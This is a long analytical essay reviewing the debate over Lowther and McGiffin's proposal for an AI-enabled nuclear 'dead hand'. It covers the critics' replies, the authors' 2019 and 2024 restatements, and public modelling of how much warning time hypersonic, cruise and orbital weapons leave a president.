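O'Brien rejected both the proposal and the reasons for it. At the end of 2019, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published the essay *Bad Idea* in reply. It concedes that Lowther and McGiffin's diagnosis "may be correct" but argues that their prescription is wrong because they underestimate how easily AI could cause a catastrophic mistake.

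The essay treats both AI and NC3 as collections of many different systems, so AI might be useful in one part of the network and useless in another. It might help process data from early-warning satellites, for example, but do nothing to secure radio links. It could also monitor sites that hold nuclear material, defend against cyberattacks and support some decisions. The essay argues that a "true" dead hand, which would take people out of the launch decision, is dangerous because officers have stopped false alarms by questioning their machines, and because the AI of 2019 still made mistakes at much less dangerous tasks, such as driving cars and recognising faces.

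The CSIS essay does not propose a way to give a president more time to respond. If a president really may have only a few minutes, keeping a human in charge does not add to them. A reader who accepts that the time is so short must therefore look for another remedy, such as forces and command posts that could survive an attack, or accept that the president might not be able to respond in time.

### AI in the network but not in the launch decision

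Reiner and Wehsener replied in November 2019. Both worked at Technology for Global Security, a San Francisco Bay Area think tank, and Reiner had been a Pentagon official and a member of the National Security Council staff. They complained that the public debate had not got beyond "*Terminator* GIFs and exasperated tweets". They also thought Lowther and McGiffin's phrase "automated strategic response system" was too vague to discuss.

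Reiner and Wehsener thought AI was already part of NC3, since both superpowers had built the most advanced AI of the Cold War into their early-warning systems. A modernisation programme was about to replace much of the old equipment, and defence contractors tend to install whatever new technology they can. Reiner and Wehsener therefore wanted to know where AI would be used, how much of it there would be and at what risk. They did not think the United States needed a dead hand, even if its rivals were adding AI to their own networks. They wanted Silicon Valley specialists to join the discussion, and their own organisation was working to involve them.

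Their main contribution was an attempt to count the parts of NC3 that could use deep learning, the kind of AI that learns patterns from large amounts of data through layered networks. They proceeded in three steps:

1. They searched unclassified sources for the systems that make up NC3 and found about 99.
2. They interviewed experts on AI and on NC3, and judged that about 39 percent of the 99 systems were plausible candidates for deep learning. This is about 39 systems.
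3. They applied this share to the whole network and arrived at "93-plus" systems.

The third step depends on the size of the network, and Reiner and Wehsener cite estimates from 107 to 240 systems. Their figure fits only the highest estimate, since 39 percent of 240 is about 94, while 39 percent of 107 is about 42.

Later evidence favours a high total. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate of 250 NC3 systems, and the Air Force alone owns more than 100, according to a 2025 article by the retired general Jack Shanahan. But a high total also makes the sample less reliable. Reiner and Wehsener had looked at nearly all the systems if there were 107, but if there were 240, they had not seen 141, and there is no evidence that these resemble the ones described in public. In that case, the number of systems that could use deep learning would be between 39, if none of the unseen systems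 could, and 180, if all of them could.

Reiner and Wehsener do not list the systems they judged plausible or explain how the experts reached their judgments, so nobody can repeat that step. They also left out space systems, many of which they regard as prime candidates, so the count could be too low.

They acknowledge that none of the designers they had spoken to had mentioned any plan to put deep learning into these systems. The figure therefore measures opportunities to make such changes, not what the Pentagon intended or how many of the changes would be safe.

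The examples they name are mostly communications equipment, including a receiver terminal, submarine radio rooms and a satellite service. Deep learning might help this equipment process signals, but it would not decide whether to fire. The count therefore supports their claim that AI could spread widely through NC3 without anyone building a dead hand.

Reiner and Wehsener worry that errors would accumulate as more parts of the network came to rely on deep learning. If a report passed through ten components, each right 99 percent of the time and failing independently, all ten would be right only about 90 percent of the time. Reiner and Wehsener also ask how deep learning would affect the rule that two different kinds of sensor must confirm an attack. If similar software processed the data from both, a single flaw might affect both.

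### From 2022 to 2026

Later writers in this camp have worried more about how AI might affect the information a president receives than about an automatic launch. In *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, Rautenbach (2022) thought AI might sort intelligence much faster than people and without their fear or anger, but might also fail when real events differed from its training data, while still appearing accurate. Rautenbach therefore wanted governments to give leaders more time, either by giving up launch on warning or by taking silo missiles off high alert.

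Lowther and McGiffin would use AI to cope with shorter decision times, whereas Rautenbach would lengthen the decision time so that people could check the AI. His remedy works only to the extent that the United States controls how much time it has. It can choose not to launch on warning, but if an enemy can destroy the command network within minutes, taking missiles off alert won't protect its ability to order retaliation.

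Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's AI chief in 2019, publicly rejected the proposal at the time. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, still holds that only people should decide to launch. But he considers automated launch one of the easier dangers to deal with, because governments understand it well and can forbid it. He is more concerned about AI that influences nuclear decisions indirectly.

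Shanahan expects AI to affect nuclear decisions indirectly, through image-recognition software, sensors and information networks that are not formally part of NC3. An intelligence analyst might, for example, use a chatbot to draft an assessment of an enemy's conventional forces, and nuclear planners might later rely on the assessment without knowing that AI had shaped it. In 2025 he found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or into its formal procedures for nuclear decisions, but he thought its use in neighbouring systems "all but certain". He recommends that officials disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, and that governments study how errors might spread between systems.

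Shanahan's defence of human control is less persuasive where he argues that machines cannot replicate human reasoning, common sense or moral judgment. In the same passage he expects AI to match or exceed people at more and more national security tasks, so a rule based on machines being worse than people would weaken as AI improved. O'Brien's argument from accountability avoids this problem because it does not depend on what the machine can do.

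The most recent assessment supports part of Shanahan's forecast. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (June 2026) revisit an article they wrote two years earlier on the risks and benefits of nuclear AI. They report that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's plans for AI. Some nuclear work continues, such as protecting NC3 from cyberattack, but the department is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, military operations and office work. It has used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in recent operations in Iran.

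AI has moved fastest into the kind of work that Shanahan thought could influence nuclear decisions from outside NC3. Reiner and Wehsener considered it possible that deep learning would be widely used inside NC3. That does not seem to have been a priority, although secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to be sure.

Johnson raises a problem for anyone who would let AI advise but not decide. Officers who have seen a system perform well may come to trust its recommendations over their own judgment, and follow them even when other information points the other way. A person would still give the order, but in practice the AI would have made the decision. Johnson therefore does not think a ban on automated launch is enough. This objection does not rule out using AI in the network, but it does mean that keeping a human in the loop is a weaker safeguard than it seems.

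### What the academic journals did with the proposal

Lowther and McGiffin's direct critics wrote mainly in magazines and on websites. The main peer-reviewed journals on strategy do not appear to have published a direct reply:

- *Survival* carried an article by Mark Fitzpatrick on AI and nuclear command and control in its June–July 2019 issue, before the proposal came out.
- The *Journal of Strategic Studies* published Johnson's article, which covers much of the same ground, including shrinking decision times and the delegation of force to machines. Johnson also uses DARPA's KAIROS programme to illustrate how AI might work in NC3, in terms close to Lowther and McGiffin's, but cites DARPA and never mentions them.
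- *Strategic Studies Quarterly* published another article by Johnson in 2020, on AI as a threat to strategic stability in general.

The political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz mention the proposal briefly in *Delegating Destruction* (*International Organization*, 2026), as they did in their 2025 paper. They divide the literature into "optimists" and "pessimists" about nuclear automation. The main optimist argument they describe is that decision time is shrinking, an argument also made in the 2019 article. They add that very few scholars advocate automating nuclear use, and that even the relative optimists see substantial risk in removing people from the decision. Their own experiments test a separate question, whether automation makes nuclear threats more credible.

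Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (*Texas National Security Review*), addresses more directly why a government might want such a system. Building on what he told Field in 2019, he argues that states with more confidence in their second strike are less likely to use AI in dangerous ways. He also thinks the effect of AI may change over time, because people tend to trust a new technology too much at first and may trust it too little once it has improved.

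The lack of direct replies may reflect limited interest in NC3 as much as the proposal itself. Hays found in 2026 that NC3 modernisation had still received less attention from scholars and policymakers than the new missiles, bombers and submarines.

### Whether the critics read the article fairly

Lowther later complained that critics had turned the article into a "straw man", since AI was only one of its four alternatives. He had some grounds. Field listed the other three options but concluded that the authors "clearly appear to favor" the AI one. As evidence, Field quoted a passage on deterrence from the article's conclusion, but the passage never mentions AI and would support any of the four options equally well.

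Field could have found better evidence in the article's title and structure. It was reasonable to conclude that the authors leaned towards AI, but "clearly" was too strong a word for such a heavily hedged proposal.

Other critics simplified the proposal more. O'Brien first wrote, accurately, that Lowther and McGiffin wanted the United States to *consider* an autonomous system, but later in the same reply he wrote that they thought the threat made one necessary. Neither he nor CSIS mentioned their other options, although the first, forces that could survive an attack, has much in common with O'Brien's own alternatives.

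Motherboard reported that the authors wanted both to make it easier for the president to launch and to build a dead hand, but they had offered these as separate solutions to the same dilemma. Singer likewise described them as "proposing" the first-strike policy, although they had expressed strong reservations about it. Tangermann wrote in *Air Force-Affiliated Researchers Want to Let AI Launch Nukes*, on the website Futurism, that the authors thought the United States "needs to develop" the system, whereas they had written that it "may need to".

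The stronger reading of the proposal has lasted. In August 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz still cited Lowther and McGiffin in War on the Rocks as having argued that America needs its own dead hand. Lowther and McGiffin are partly responsible for this reading, since the phrase comes from their title.

Most of the critics' objections do not depend on how strongly Lowther and McGiffin favoured the system. The two presented it as a serious option for the United States, so critics could fairly ask whether it would work and who would be responsible for what it did, even if Lowther and McGiffin had ranked it last among their options.

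## How the authors replied and restated the idea

Lowther answered the critics on 4 October 2019, again in *War on the Rocks*. He signed the reply alone but wrote mostly as "we", for himself and McGiffin. By then he was a professor of political science at the US Army's School of Advanced Military Studies in Kansas. He named none of his critics. O'Brien's article had appeared three weeks earlier, but the CSIS essay and Reiner and Wehsener's article, which came closest to the debate he wanted, had not yet been published.

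### The October 2019 reply

Lowther admitted that he and McGiffin had perhaps been naive not to expect so much attention, most of it critical. He granted that the title was provocative but called the argument "far more nuanced than just those few words". He accused critics of making a straw man of the article and burning it "for heresy". His one example was the claim that he and McGiffin wanted to hand nuclear decisions to devices like the Amazon Echo, a household speaker.

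Other critics had read the article more closely. Field's phrase about giving AI "control over the launch button" fairly describes the process the August article proposed, except that it omits the president's advance approval of the options.

Lowther wanted people to discuss the condition of NC3. He pointed to an unclassified study by David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, William LaPlante, a former head of Air Force acquisition, and Robert Haddick. They found that the network had suffered from "benign neglect", because people take communications equipment for granted, and that the United States could not guarantee deterrence without modernising it on a large scale. Lowther largely agreed but doubted that newer versions of the same components would save enough time. He wanted the government to redesign the whole system. He repeated that AI was one of four alternatives, and said that he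 and McGiffin had arrived at such a radical idea only by taking an "unbounded look" at the problem.

The reply gives a clearer deadline than the August article did, as Lowther worries that a president may be unable to evaluate the attack, choose a response and send the order before both the thick line and the thin line fail. Besides the new missiles, he lists cyberattacks and electromagnetic pulse, a surge of energy from a nuclear explosion that can disable electronics. The risk of losing communications partly answers the objection that American submarines would survive a first strike, since their crews would still need an order. But it also makes AI a less obvious remedy, because software that picks a response in seconds must still send the order over the same radios and satellites. If an enemy can destroy those links before the order goes out, sturdier links and more relay aircraft would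 help more than faster software.

Lowther treated his critics largely as arms control advocates who wanted a smaller arsenal, and wrote that he had never meant to convert them. He thought many of them considered it heresy to concede that NC3 might be fragile. That description does not fit O'Brien or Singer, who both wanted to spend money on the problem, though not on automation.

The reply also makes a newer argument about competition. According to Lowther, Russia and China have no moral qualms about military AI, so the United States must develop it first. He predicts that this rivalry may force Washington to adopt technologies that its leaders "confidently suggest will never happen". This argument fits poorly with his complaint about the straw man, because he defends AI as one option among four but then writes that it is certain to have a profound influence on war and will play a central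 role.

Being first may well matter for AI in intelligence or cyber defence, but it is much harder to see what a country gains by being first to automate retaliation. The aim is to persuade an enemy that a response will come, and a rival's system does not reduce a country's own ability to respond. The United States went decades without building a counterpart to the Soviet Perimeter system.

### Deciding before detecting

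Lowther now described the August idea, in which the president decides how to respond before an attack, as a change from "detect-decide-direct" to "decide-detect-direct". A decision made in advance has to be a rule, such as "if an enemy attacks the missile silos, carry out this plan".

After the sensors detect an attack, somebody or something must still match the rule to it. Lowther is much vaguer about this step than the August article, writing only that if the process changes, "AI will play a role."

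The role could be small. A president could give sealed instructions to the commander of NORAD, or to the general aboard the airborne command post, and let that officer decide whether the attack matched them. This would save the time the president now spends hearing the options and choosing, and it would leave a person who could doubt the warning. The enormous power it would give an officer is a serious objection, but the same objection applies to software. Lowther does not discuss this possibility. His case for deciding early is separate from his case for AI, and a reader could accept either one alone.

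### Whether layers of checks leave room for speed

Lowther replies that sceptics expect AI to be right every time before it may replace people, although people make mistakes under stress, fall into groupthink and have their own biases. He argues that the world has avoided nuclear miscalculation "not by ensuring individual perfection but by taking a layered approach to security", and that AI would need the same approach.

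He is right that the fair comparison is between whole systems. A flawed machine inside a well-designed set of checks could be safer than a flawed officer without them. As an invented example, suppose three independent checks each mistake one false alarm in a hundred for a real attack. If all three must agree before the system acts, it would act on only one false alarm in a million.

Checks can also stop a response to a real attack. If each of the three checks misses 5 percent of real attacks, a system that requires all three to agree would miss about 14 percent, which is the failure Lowther fears. Requiring any two to agree would be a better compromise, because the system would then miss fewer than 1 percent of real attacks and let through about three false alarms in 10,000. Computers could take this vote almost instantly, so some checks need not slow the response much.

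The arithmetic depends on two conditions that may not hold in his own scenario. The checks must be independent, so that one software fault or one hacker cannot make them all wrong, and several sensors must be able to see the missile in time. However fast the software is, radar cannot confirm a satellite's report until the missile comes within its range. If a low-flying cruise missile appears on a single radar five minutes from its target, the system has little to compare. It would have to act on one source or wait and risk losing the chance to respond before impact.

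Many of the layers that Lowther credits with keeping the peace are people, from NORAD's staff to the launch crews. People can catch mistakes that several computers might share, but they take minutes. A system fast enough for a president with "at most, six minutes", as Lowther and McGiffin put it in August, would have to drop or shorten most of these human checks. Lowther's argument therefore supports adding AI to the existing checks far better than replacing them.

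Perimeter was automated and had layers of checks. In *Deterring or Spiralling?*, a report for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto (2025) expect that another country's dead hand would need much the same checks, for signs of a nuclear attack, dead communication links and silence from political leaders. These checks become useful only after the first weapons have landed. Perimeter could wait until then, whereas Lowther and McGiffin wanted a response ready before the attack had disabled the network.

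The Carnegie Endowment (2019), an American research institute, sorts a president's choice into four outcomes. Holding fire during a false alarm is a close call, and launching in response to a real attack is what the system is meant to do. The two disasters are launching on a false alarm and failing to respond to a real attack. Carnegie blames these on time pressure, the fog of war and the belief that a president must either launch at once or do nothing. More layers in the decision make a mistaken launch less likely, and a faster response makes a failure to respond less likely, but these goals conflict when a president has only minutes to decide.

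An article in War on the Rocks proposes easing the time pressure with a "decide-under-attack" posture, in which the president acts deliberately on evidence of an attack instead of rushing to respond before the missiles land. The article traces that pressure to 1979, when the United States adopted launch under attack because it feared that a Soviet strike on the Minuteman silos and command sites would leave it unable to retaliate. The posture needs no automation, but the president must still be able to send orders after the first explosions, which Lowther doubts.

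Lowther also expected AI's limitations to fade within "one, five, or ten years". He compared its prospects with the Apollo programme, which put astronauts on the Moon less than seven years after Kennedy's challenge. AI has advanced very quickly since 2019. But NASA flew several missions around the Earth and the Moon before it attempted a landing, whereas nobody can rehearse detecting a real nuclear attack, as Lowther and McGiffin had conceded in August.

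### The March 2024 article

Lowther and McGiffin returned to the idea in "America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever", which War on the Rocks published on 28 March 2024. Lowther had said the 2019 title was meant to attract readers. Their reuse of the phrase, with "More than Ever" added, suggests that they had come to mean it more literally.

Ellison and colleagues quote the new description of the system. The system would "detect an inbound attack more rapidly than the current system" and allow the president either to "manually direct forces to respond" or to "automatically execute the president’s pre-selected response options".

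The two articles differ most on who chooses the response. In the 2019 version, the president approved a set of options and the software then picked among them. Lowther and McGiffin wrote that the system "itself would determine the response" based on its own assessment of the threat, and they mentioned no way for the president to take over. In the 2024 version, the president can still give the order personally, and the automatic response carries out what the president has selected. This softens the proposal and answers part of the criticism that AI would control the launch button.

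However, the automatic half of the system may differ little from the 2019 version. The president preselects "options", in the plural, so something must still choose the one that suits the attack. If software chooses, it again determines the response within limits the president has set. If the president instead selects one plan for every attack, less is left to the software, but the plan may be badly out of proportion to the attack.

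It is also unclear when the president would choose between the manual and automatic modes. The president might choose after hearing the warning, and would then still decide whether to launch. The president might instead switch on the automatic mode in advance, so that nobody had to act when the attack came. Only the second arrangement would work if the president were already dead, and only it deserves the name "dead hand".

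Manual control helps least with the problem that led Lowther and McGiffin to propose the system. Faster detection would give the president some extra time, but the president would still have to understand the situation and choose a response. If six minutes is too short for that, as they argued in 2019, the manual mode would fail in the case they fear, and the system would have to rely on the automatic mode.

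Ellison and colleagues see another problem with automatically carrying out a president's earlier choices. If a president dies, the government continues, and the legal successor might decide not to retaliate or might want to end the war. An automatic response would take that choice away. They see this as a particular difficulty for democracies, because it treats the survival of a few leaders as though it were the survival of the country. Lowther would presumably answer that the successor may not be able to reach anyone in time, but a system that fired within minutes would do so before anyone knew whether that was the case.

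They also doubt that a person's presence guarantees much. They compare a dead hand to Gospel and Lavender, Israeli software that helps officers choose bombing targets. They cite press reports that the officers did not have to check carefully why the software had picked a target. A president in the manual mode would have far more at stake than those officers, but might have even less time to question the system's findings.

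### What Lowther and McGiffin have said since

McGiffin stood by the claim that spring on NucleCast, the ANWA Deterrence Center podcast that Lowther hosts, in an episode released by early May 2024. According to the notes for the episode, *Enhancing Decision-Making*, the two men discussed "the need for an AI-enabled NC3 system with a dead hand" and the strengths and weaknesses of such a system. They also proposed AI tools to improve and speed up the decision process. The dead hand was now one part of a broader system that would also help people make decisions.

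By then McGiffin had co-founded the National Institute for Deterrence Studies and become its vice president for education. Lowther was its vice president for research by October 2024. They returned to AI on the institute's podcast, The NIDS View, with a different emphasis. *Keeping AI Honest in Nuclear Command and Control* (2024) was a conversation with Jonathan Cefalu, founder of Preamble, about making AI in these systems more trustworthy. In *AI in NC3*, they considered whether a risk assessment method like the one used for civilian nuclear power could apply to AI in nuclear command.

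The notes to these two episodes cover benefits, risks and human factors and do not mention a dead hand. Lowther also interviewed Angela Sheffield, who directs AI programmes at the defence contractor SAIC, for NucleCast's *AI and Nuclear Command*, and the notes again present AI as a way to improve decisions. This is weak evidence of a change of mind, since notes summarise only part of a conversation and some of the views were the guests'. But the question of how to make AI reliable, which had received a few sentences in 2019, had become a main topic.

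Lowther departed most clearly from the proposal in an article about NATO, *The Evolving Context for Deterrence* (Lowther and Cimbala 2024). He and Cimbala cite the 2019 article on attack-time compression and repeat that leaders might have only a few minutes before warheads arrive. They write that the problem is worse in Europe because Russian bases are closer. Yet they conclude that the "only viable option" may be a secure second strike, which would let leaders ride out an attack, determine whether it was conventional or nuclear, and respond accordingly.

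This was the first of the four options in 2019, when Lowther and McGiffin warned of its costs. Lowther and Cimbala also want NATO to field hypersonic weapons and other capabilities like Russia's, partly in the hope that Moscow will negotiate. This resembles the 2019 option of "equivalent danger". They do not propose an automated response, but they do not withdraw the American proposal either. They are writing about an alliance whose members must agree before it uses nuclear weapons, so Lowther may still think the United States needs something different.

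But their reasons would also apply to the United States. Riding out an attack shows whether the warheads were nuclear, which a system that responds before impact cannot determine for certain. Lowther and Cimbala also expect that Russia would probably launch a cyberattack on American warning and nuclear command networks before using a nuclear weapon. That strengthens Lowther's fear of losing the network, but an automated system would depend on those same networks for evidence of an attack.

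## Whether new missiles leave too little time to retaliate

Lowther has argued since 2019 that new missiles could leave a president only a few minutes to respond to an attack. That time depends on the missile's speed, how far away it is launched, and when a sensor first detects it. The weapons he and McGiffin named differ too much in these respects for one figure to cover them all.

### The time that older missiles leave

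New missiles are usually compared with a Russian ICBM, which takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (Wright and Fetter, 2026) sets out a timeline for an ICBM attack. Satellites detect the launch within a minute, and officers notify the president about four to nine minutes after launch. By about minute ten, the head of STRATCOM has briefed the president on the options and radars have confirmed the attack. The president then consults advisers until about minute 17, which leaves 13 minutes for the order to go out and crews to launch.

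A president therefore has only about seven minutes to deliberate even against an ordinary ICBM. Lowther and McGiffin warn that a president may have "at most, six minutes to make a decision", which is only slightly less. They also cite a six-minute figure from the RAND engineer Rich Moore, but that is the whole flight time of a hypersonic cruise missile.

Lowther and McGiffin acknowledge that submarine-launched missiles have taken about 15 minutes to reach the United States since the Cold War. A new weapon therefore leaves the president less time than before only if it arrives in less than 15 minutes, or if American sensors detect or confirm it much later.

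### Glide vehicles

The Avangard drops back into the upper atmosphere soon after its rocket burns out, then glides to its target. O'Brien replied to Lowther and McGiffin that such a weapon is slower than an ordinary ICBM over long distances, so it gives leaders more warning. Bombers would have more time to leave their airfields, and the president more time to reach safety or order a response. The president might not know where each weapon would land, but would probably know how many were coming.

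O'Brien is only partly right about the speed. *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* (Tracy and Wright, 2021) simulates the flight of the HTV-2, an experimental American glider, and of a ballistic warhead of the same weight on the same rocket. In the simulation, the glider starts to glide about ten minutes after launch, 3,100 km from the launch site, at 6.1 km a second. This is roughly Mach 18, close to the speed Russia claims for the Avangard. But air resistance slows the glider throughout its glide, and a glider that starts at about this speed has lost half of it after 6,000 km.

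A ballistic warhead spends most of its flight above the atmosphere, where nothing slows it. On its normal path, however, it climbs more than 1,000 km and has further to travel. An attacker can instead fire the missile on a flatter path, a "depressed trajectory", which is shorter but uses more energy. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, draw on this modelling for their comparison of flight times:

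| Distance | Ballistic missile, normal path | Glider | Ballistic missile, flat path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 km | 25 minutes | 19 minutes | about 17 minutes |
| 8,500 km | 31 minutes | 28 minutes | about 24 minutes |

A glider therefore arrives later than a ballistic missile on a flat path, but three to six minutes sooner than one on the normal path. O'Brien's claim holds only for the first comparison. The three-to-six-minute advantage is far smaller than the one General John Hyten, then head of STRATCOM, described to senators in February 2019. He said that a hypersonic weapon might take half the 30 minutes of a ballistic missile, or even less, depending on its design and launch point. The launch point matters because any type of missile arrives sooner when launched from nearby.

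The trade publication Breaking Defense (2021) questioned whether modelling based on the HTV-2, which last flew in 2011, was a good guide to newer gliders, and noted that Tracy and Wright accepted that better designs would significantly change their results. A glider that lost less speed would narrow the gap, but air resistance can only slow it down, so it is unlikely to arrive much earlier, if at all, than a ballistic warhead launched on a flat path by the same rocket. Most of the public calculations come from Wright, Fetter and a few co-authors, so they do not independently confirm one another.

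Lowther and McGiffin also say that gliders are hard to detect. Tracy and Wright found that this is true for radar but not for satellites, because air friction heats a glider's surface to well over 1,000 degrees, which makes it visible in infrared. In their model, the older American warning satellites could detect a typical glider for its first 19 minutes of gliding, which cover about three-quarters of its maximum range. The newer ones could detect it for nearly the whole glide. By the time it had cooled enough to escape the newer satellites, it could turn aside by only about 200 km. It would then threaten an area the size of Pennsylvania, so its approximate target would be known well before the last few seconds.

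Ground radar is different because the curve of the Earth hides a low-flying glider until it is within a few hundred kilometres. This matters because the president can launch the silo missiles on warning only once both kinds of sensor have confirmed the attack. Fetter and Sankaran work through an attack from the Russian missile base at Dombarovsky on the silos around Minot, North Dakota, which would pass almost directly over the American radar in Greenland:

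- The radar would detect the glider nine minutes later than it would detect a ballistic warhead on the normal path.
- The glider would arrive three minutes earlier.
- To get all the silo missiles away in time, the president would have to give the order at least nine minutes before impact.
- After radar confirmation, the president would therefore have two minutes to decide instead of 14.

On other routes the radar would see the glider even later. These calculations are the modelling's best support for Lowther and McGiffin's premise, and they undermine O'Brien's view that gliders reduce the pressure on leaders. But speed accounts for only three of the 12 lost minutes. The other nine come from the requirement for radar confirmation, which the United States could change. Fetter and Sankaran suggest that it might instead accept two satellite detections, first of the rocket's flame and then of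 the hot glider. That would recover much of the lost time without automated launch. It would also weaken the safeguard, since both detections would rely on infrared. However, the two signals look very different, and separate satellite systems could pick them up.

Fetter and Sankaran also estimate that Russia, or perhaps China, would need hundreds of intercontinental gliders to threaten most of the 400 US missiles in silos. *Russian Novel Nuclear Weapons and War-Fighting Capabilities* (Warren, 2025) describes the number of Avangards as limited. A few gliders could hit command sites, but a few ballistic missiles on flat paths could do the same slightly sooner.

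### Hypersonic cruise missiles and the six minutes

The six-minute figure refers to hypersonic cruise missiles. At high altitude, Mach 5 is roughly 1.5 km a second, so a missile at that speed covers about 540 km in six minutes. To hit its target in that time, it must be launched from within that distance.

Washington is about 200 km from the open Atlantic, so a missile launched from a ship or submarine some 340 km offshore could hit it in six minutes. STRATCOM's headquarters, near Omaha, Nebraska, is more than 1,200 km from the nearest coast. Even if the missile had the range, it would need at least 13 minutes to get there from a ship at the shoreline. The six-minute threat therefore applies to Washington and other places near the sea, and hardly at all to the bomber and missile bases in the middle of the country.

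Since 2019 Russia has put one such missile into service, the Tsirkon (also spelled Zircon), and has used it against Ukraine. According to the defence blog Luftlage's *Not Quite a Diamond*, its claimed maximum range is just over 1,000 km, and nobody has confirmed that Russia deploys it with nuclear warheads. Warren calculates that a ship carrying it would have to come within a few miles of the American coast to reach even the western edge of the missile fields.

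The Tsirkon may not be a cruise missile. According to The War Zone's *Russia's Zircon May Not Be a Hypersonic Cruise Missile After All*, parts that Ukraine recovered include a solid-fuel rocket motor, and an analyst found no ordinary air intake, which an air-breathing engine needs. If the Tsirkon is a rocket that coasts after its motor burns out, it slows down in flight and does not fit Moore's description of a missile powered all the way to its target.

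True hypersonic cruise missiles also take longer to cover a given distance than gliders or manoeuvrable ballistic warheads, according to Wright and Tracy (2024). In *Hypersonic Cruise Missiles*, they modelled missiles based on the X-51A, which the United States flight-tested between 2010 and 2013. An enemy submarine close enough to hit Washington in six minutes could probably do so at least as fast with a ballistic missile, a kind of weapon that has existed for decades.

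Wright and Tracy also found that hypersonic cruise missiles are vulnerable to interception near the target because they are relatively slow. The war in Ukraine offers some related evidence. The first time Russia fired Kinzhal missiles at Kyiv after American Patriot batteries arrived there in 2023, the batteries shot down five of six. Russia calls the Kinzhal hypersonic, but Warren doubts that it is, because it manoeuvres little and may drop below Mach 5 in flight. He is also wary of Ukrainian claims to have intercepted the Tsirkon. The Ukrainian record casts doubt on Russian boasts that these weapons are unstoppable, but it provides little evidence about warning time, which the argument over automation depends on.

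Lowther and McGiffin are partly right about the six-minute missile. On Wright and Fetter's timeline, officers first notify the president between four and nine minutes after launch, so a missile from just offshore could land before the president heard of it. No human procedure like the current one could produce a decision in that time. However, although the attack would hit the people who give the order, most of the weapons that carry it out would survive.

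### Slow weapons that sensors may miss

Most land-attack cruise missiles fly slower than sound, at about a quarter of a kilometre a second, roughly the speed of an airliner. Such a missile needs 36 minutes to cover the 540 km that a hypersonic one covers in six. The slower missile may still leave less time to react, because it flies low and its launch gives off too little heat for satellites to detect easily. A radar on a 30-metre tower would first detect a missile flying 30 metres above flat ground when it was about 45 km away, three minutes before it arrived. Missiles with a stealthy shape could get closer before being detected.

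A higher radar can detect missiles from much further away. At 3,000 metres, it would detect the same missile about 250 km away, which gives more than 16 minutes of warning. This was the idea behind JLENS, an American programme that hung radars from tethered balloons and that O'Brien calls "ill-fated". Although the programme failed, it illustrates another remedy for late detection, using better sensors to give the president more time instead of only making decisions faster.

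O'Brien agrees that cruise missiles are a problem but says it is not a new one. During the Cold War, he writes, the Soviet Union could have used dozens of attack submarines to fire them at Washington, and the United States coped by dispersing its leaders among fixed and mobile sites. His argument weakens Lowther and McGiffin's claim that the balance is shifting, but it does not show that Washington is safe, and he allows that one could see the capital as permanently vulnerable to cruise missiles. He also says little about stealth, the improvement that Lowther and McGiffin stress.

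Distance protects the inland bases better than it protects Washington. A subsonic missile launched from the coast would need about 80 minutes to reach Omaha, and every missile in a salvo would have to stay undetected the whole way. If American forces detected one halfway there, leaders would have more warning than they would of an ICBM that satellites detected at launch.

The Burevestnik is a cruise missile powered by a small nuclear reactor, which could give it a range of 10,000 to 20,000 km. According to Warren, it could go around most American radars and strike with little or no warning. At the speed of an airliner, however, it would take more than 11 hours to fly 10,000 km, so an attacker would have to launch it half a day ahead and rely on it not being detected. Warren also describes serious problems in development, including early test missiles that reportedly crashed in the Arctic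 and an accident during work on the engine that killed five people. He considers the Burevestnik useful for retaliation but a poor choice for a first strike. O'Brien thinks it would be no harder to detect than other cruise missiles.

Poseidon, the nuclear-powered torpedo, is the weakest example of a weapon that leaves too little time to retaliate. Warren gives its speed as about 100 miles an hour, so it would take some 31 hours to travel 5,000 km. He expects it to explode offshore and send a radioactive wave towards the coast. O'Brien points out that it could never reach Omaha and would be unlikely to get far enough up the Chesapeake Bay to threaten leaders in Washington. It could destroy a submarine base, but the submarines already at sea would survive. Lowther and McGiffin list Poseidon among the weapons with "the potential to negate" the American command network before it can respond,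 but they do not explain how a torpedo would do that.

O'Brien also objects that President Vladimir Putin has openly said Russia built these systems to get past American missile defences. Fetter and Sankaran agree that this is probably the main reason for Russia's and China's long-range nuclear gliders. They argue that the weapons could even make deterrence more stable, because a country that is sure its missiles will get through has less reason to fire them early. But a weapon built for retaliation can also be used in a surprise attack, so US planners could not rely on Russia's stated purpose alone.

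### Whether the order would still go out

Very short warning matters most to a president who wants to launch before the missiles land. Michael Horowitz told Field in an interview that the United States does not need to do this. He said a country with a secure second strike can cope with somewhat faster attacks "because you always have the ability to retaliate". On this view, a president who has only two minutes should not use them to launch, because submarines will still be able to retaliate an hour later.

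Field reports Lowther and McGiffin's objection that a second strike means a first strike has already happened somewhere. They are right, but their own system would not stop a first strike either, even if it retaliated while the enemy's missiles were still in the air. Retaliating then might destroy weapons the enemy had not yet fired, and it would use American silo missiles before the enemy could destroy them, but the Americans under the first salvo would still die. Any advantage in preventing an attack would have to come from deterring the enemy beforehand.

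Their better objection is that the order to retaliate may never go out. Horowitz's "always" holds only if somebody with authority survives the attack and can reach the submarines. Wright and Fetter, who otherwise regard orbital weapons as no great advance, point out that an attack on the American arsenal would have to destroy hundreds of silos, dispersed bombers and hidden submarines, while an attack on the command system might need as few as five warheads, or ten to allow for failures. The most important targets would include the White House, the Pentagon, the STRATCOM base near Omaha, the bunker at Raven Rock and the air base outside Washington that serves Air Force One. With less than ten minutes' warning, the president might be unable to escape or to order a response.

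Wright and Fetter worry most about the fractional orbital bombardment system, which Lowther and McGiffin did not list. It puts a nuclear warhead into orbit and brings it down before it completes a full circle of the Earth. The Soviet Union declared one operational in 1968 and began dismantling it in 1982, and a Chinese test in 2021 revived interest in the idea. If the launch were recognised as an attack, a low orbital path from Russia would leave the president about ten minutes to act instead of 20. If the attacker disguised the weapon as an ordinary satellite, the first sign of attack would be the engine burn that brought it down, possibly only a few minutes before the explosion.

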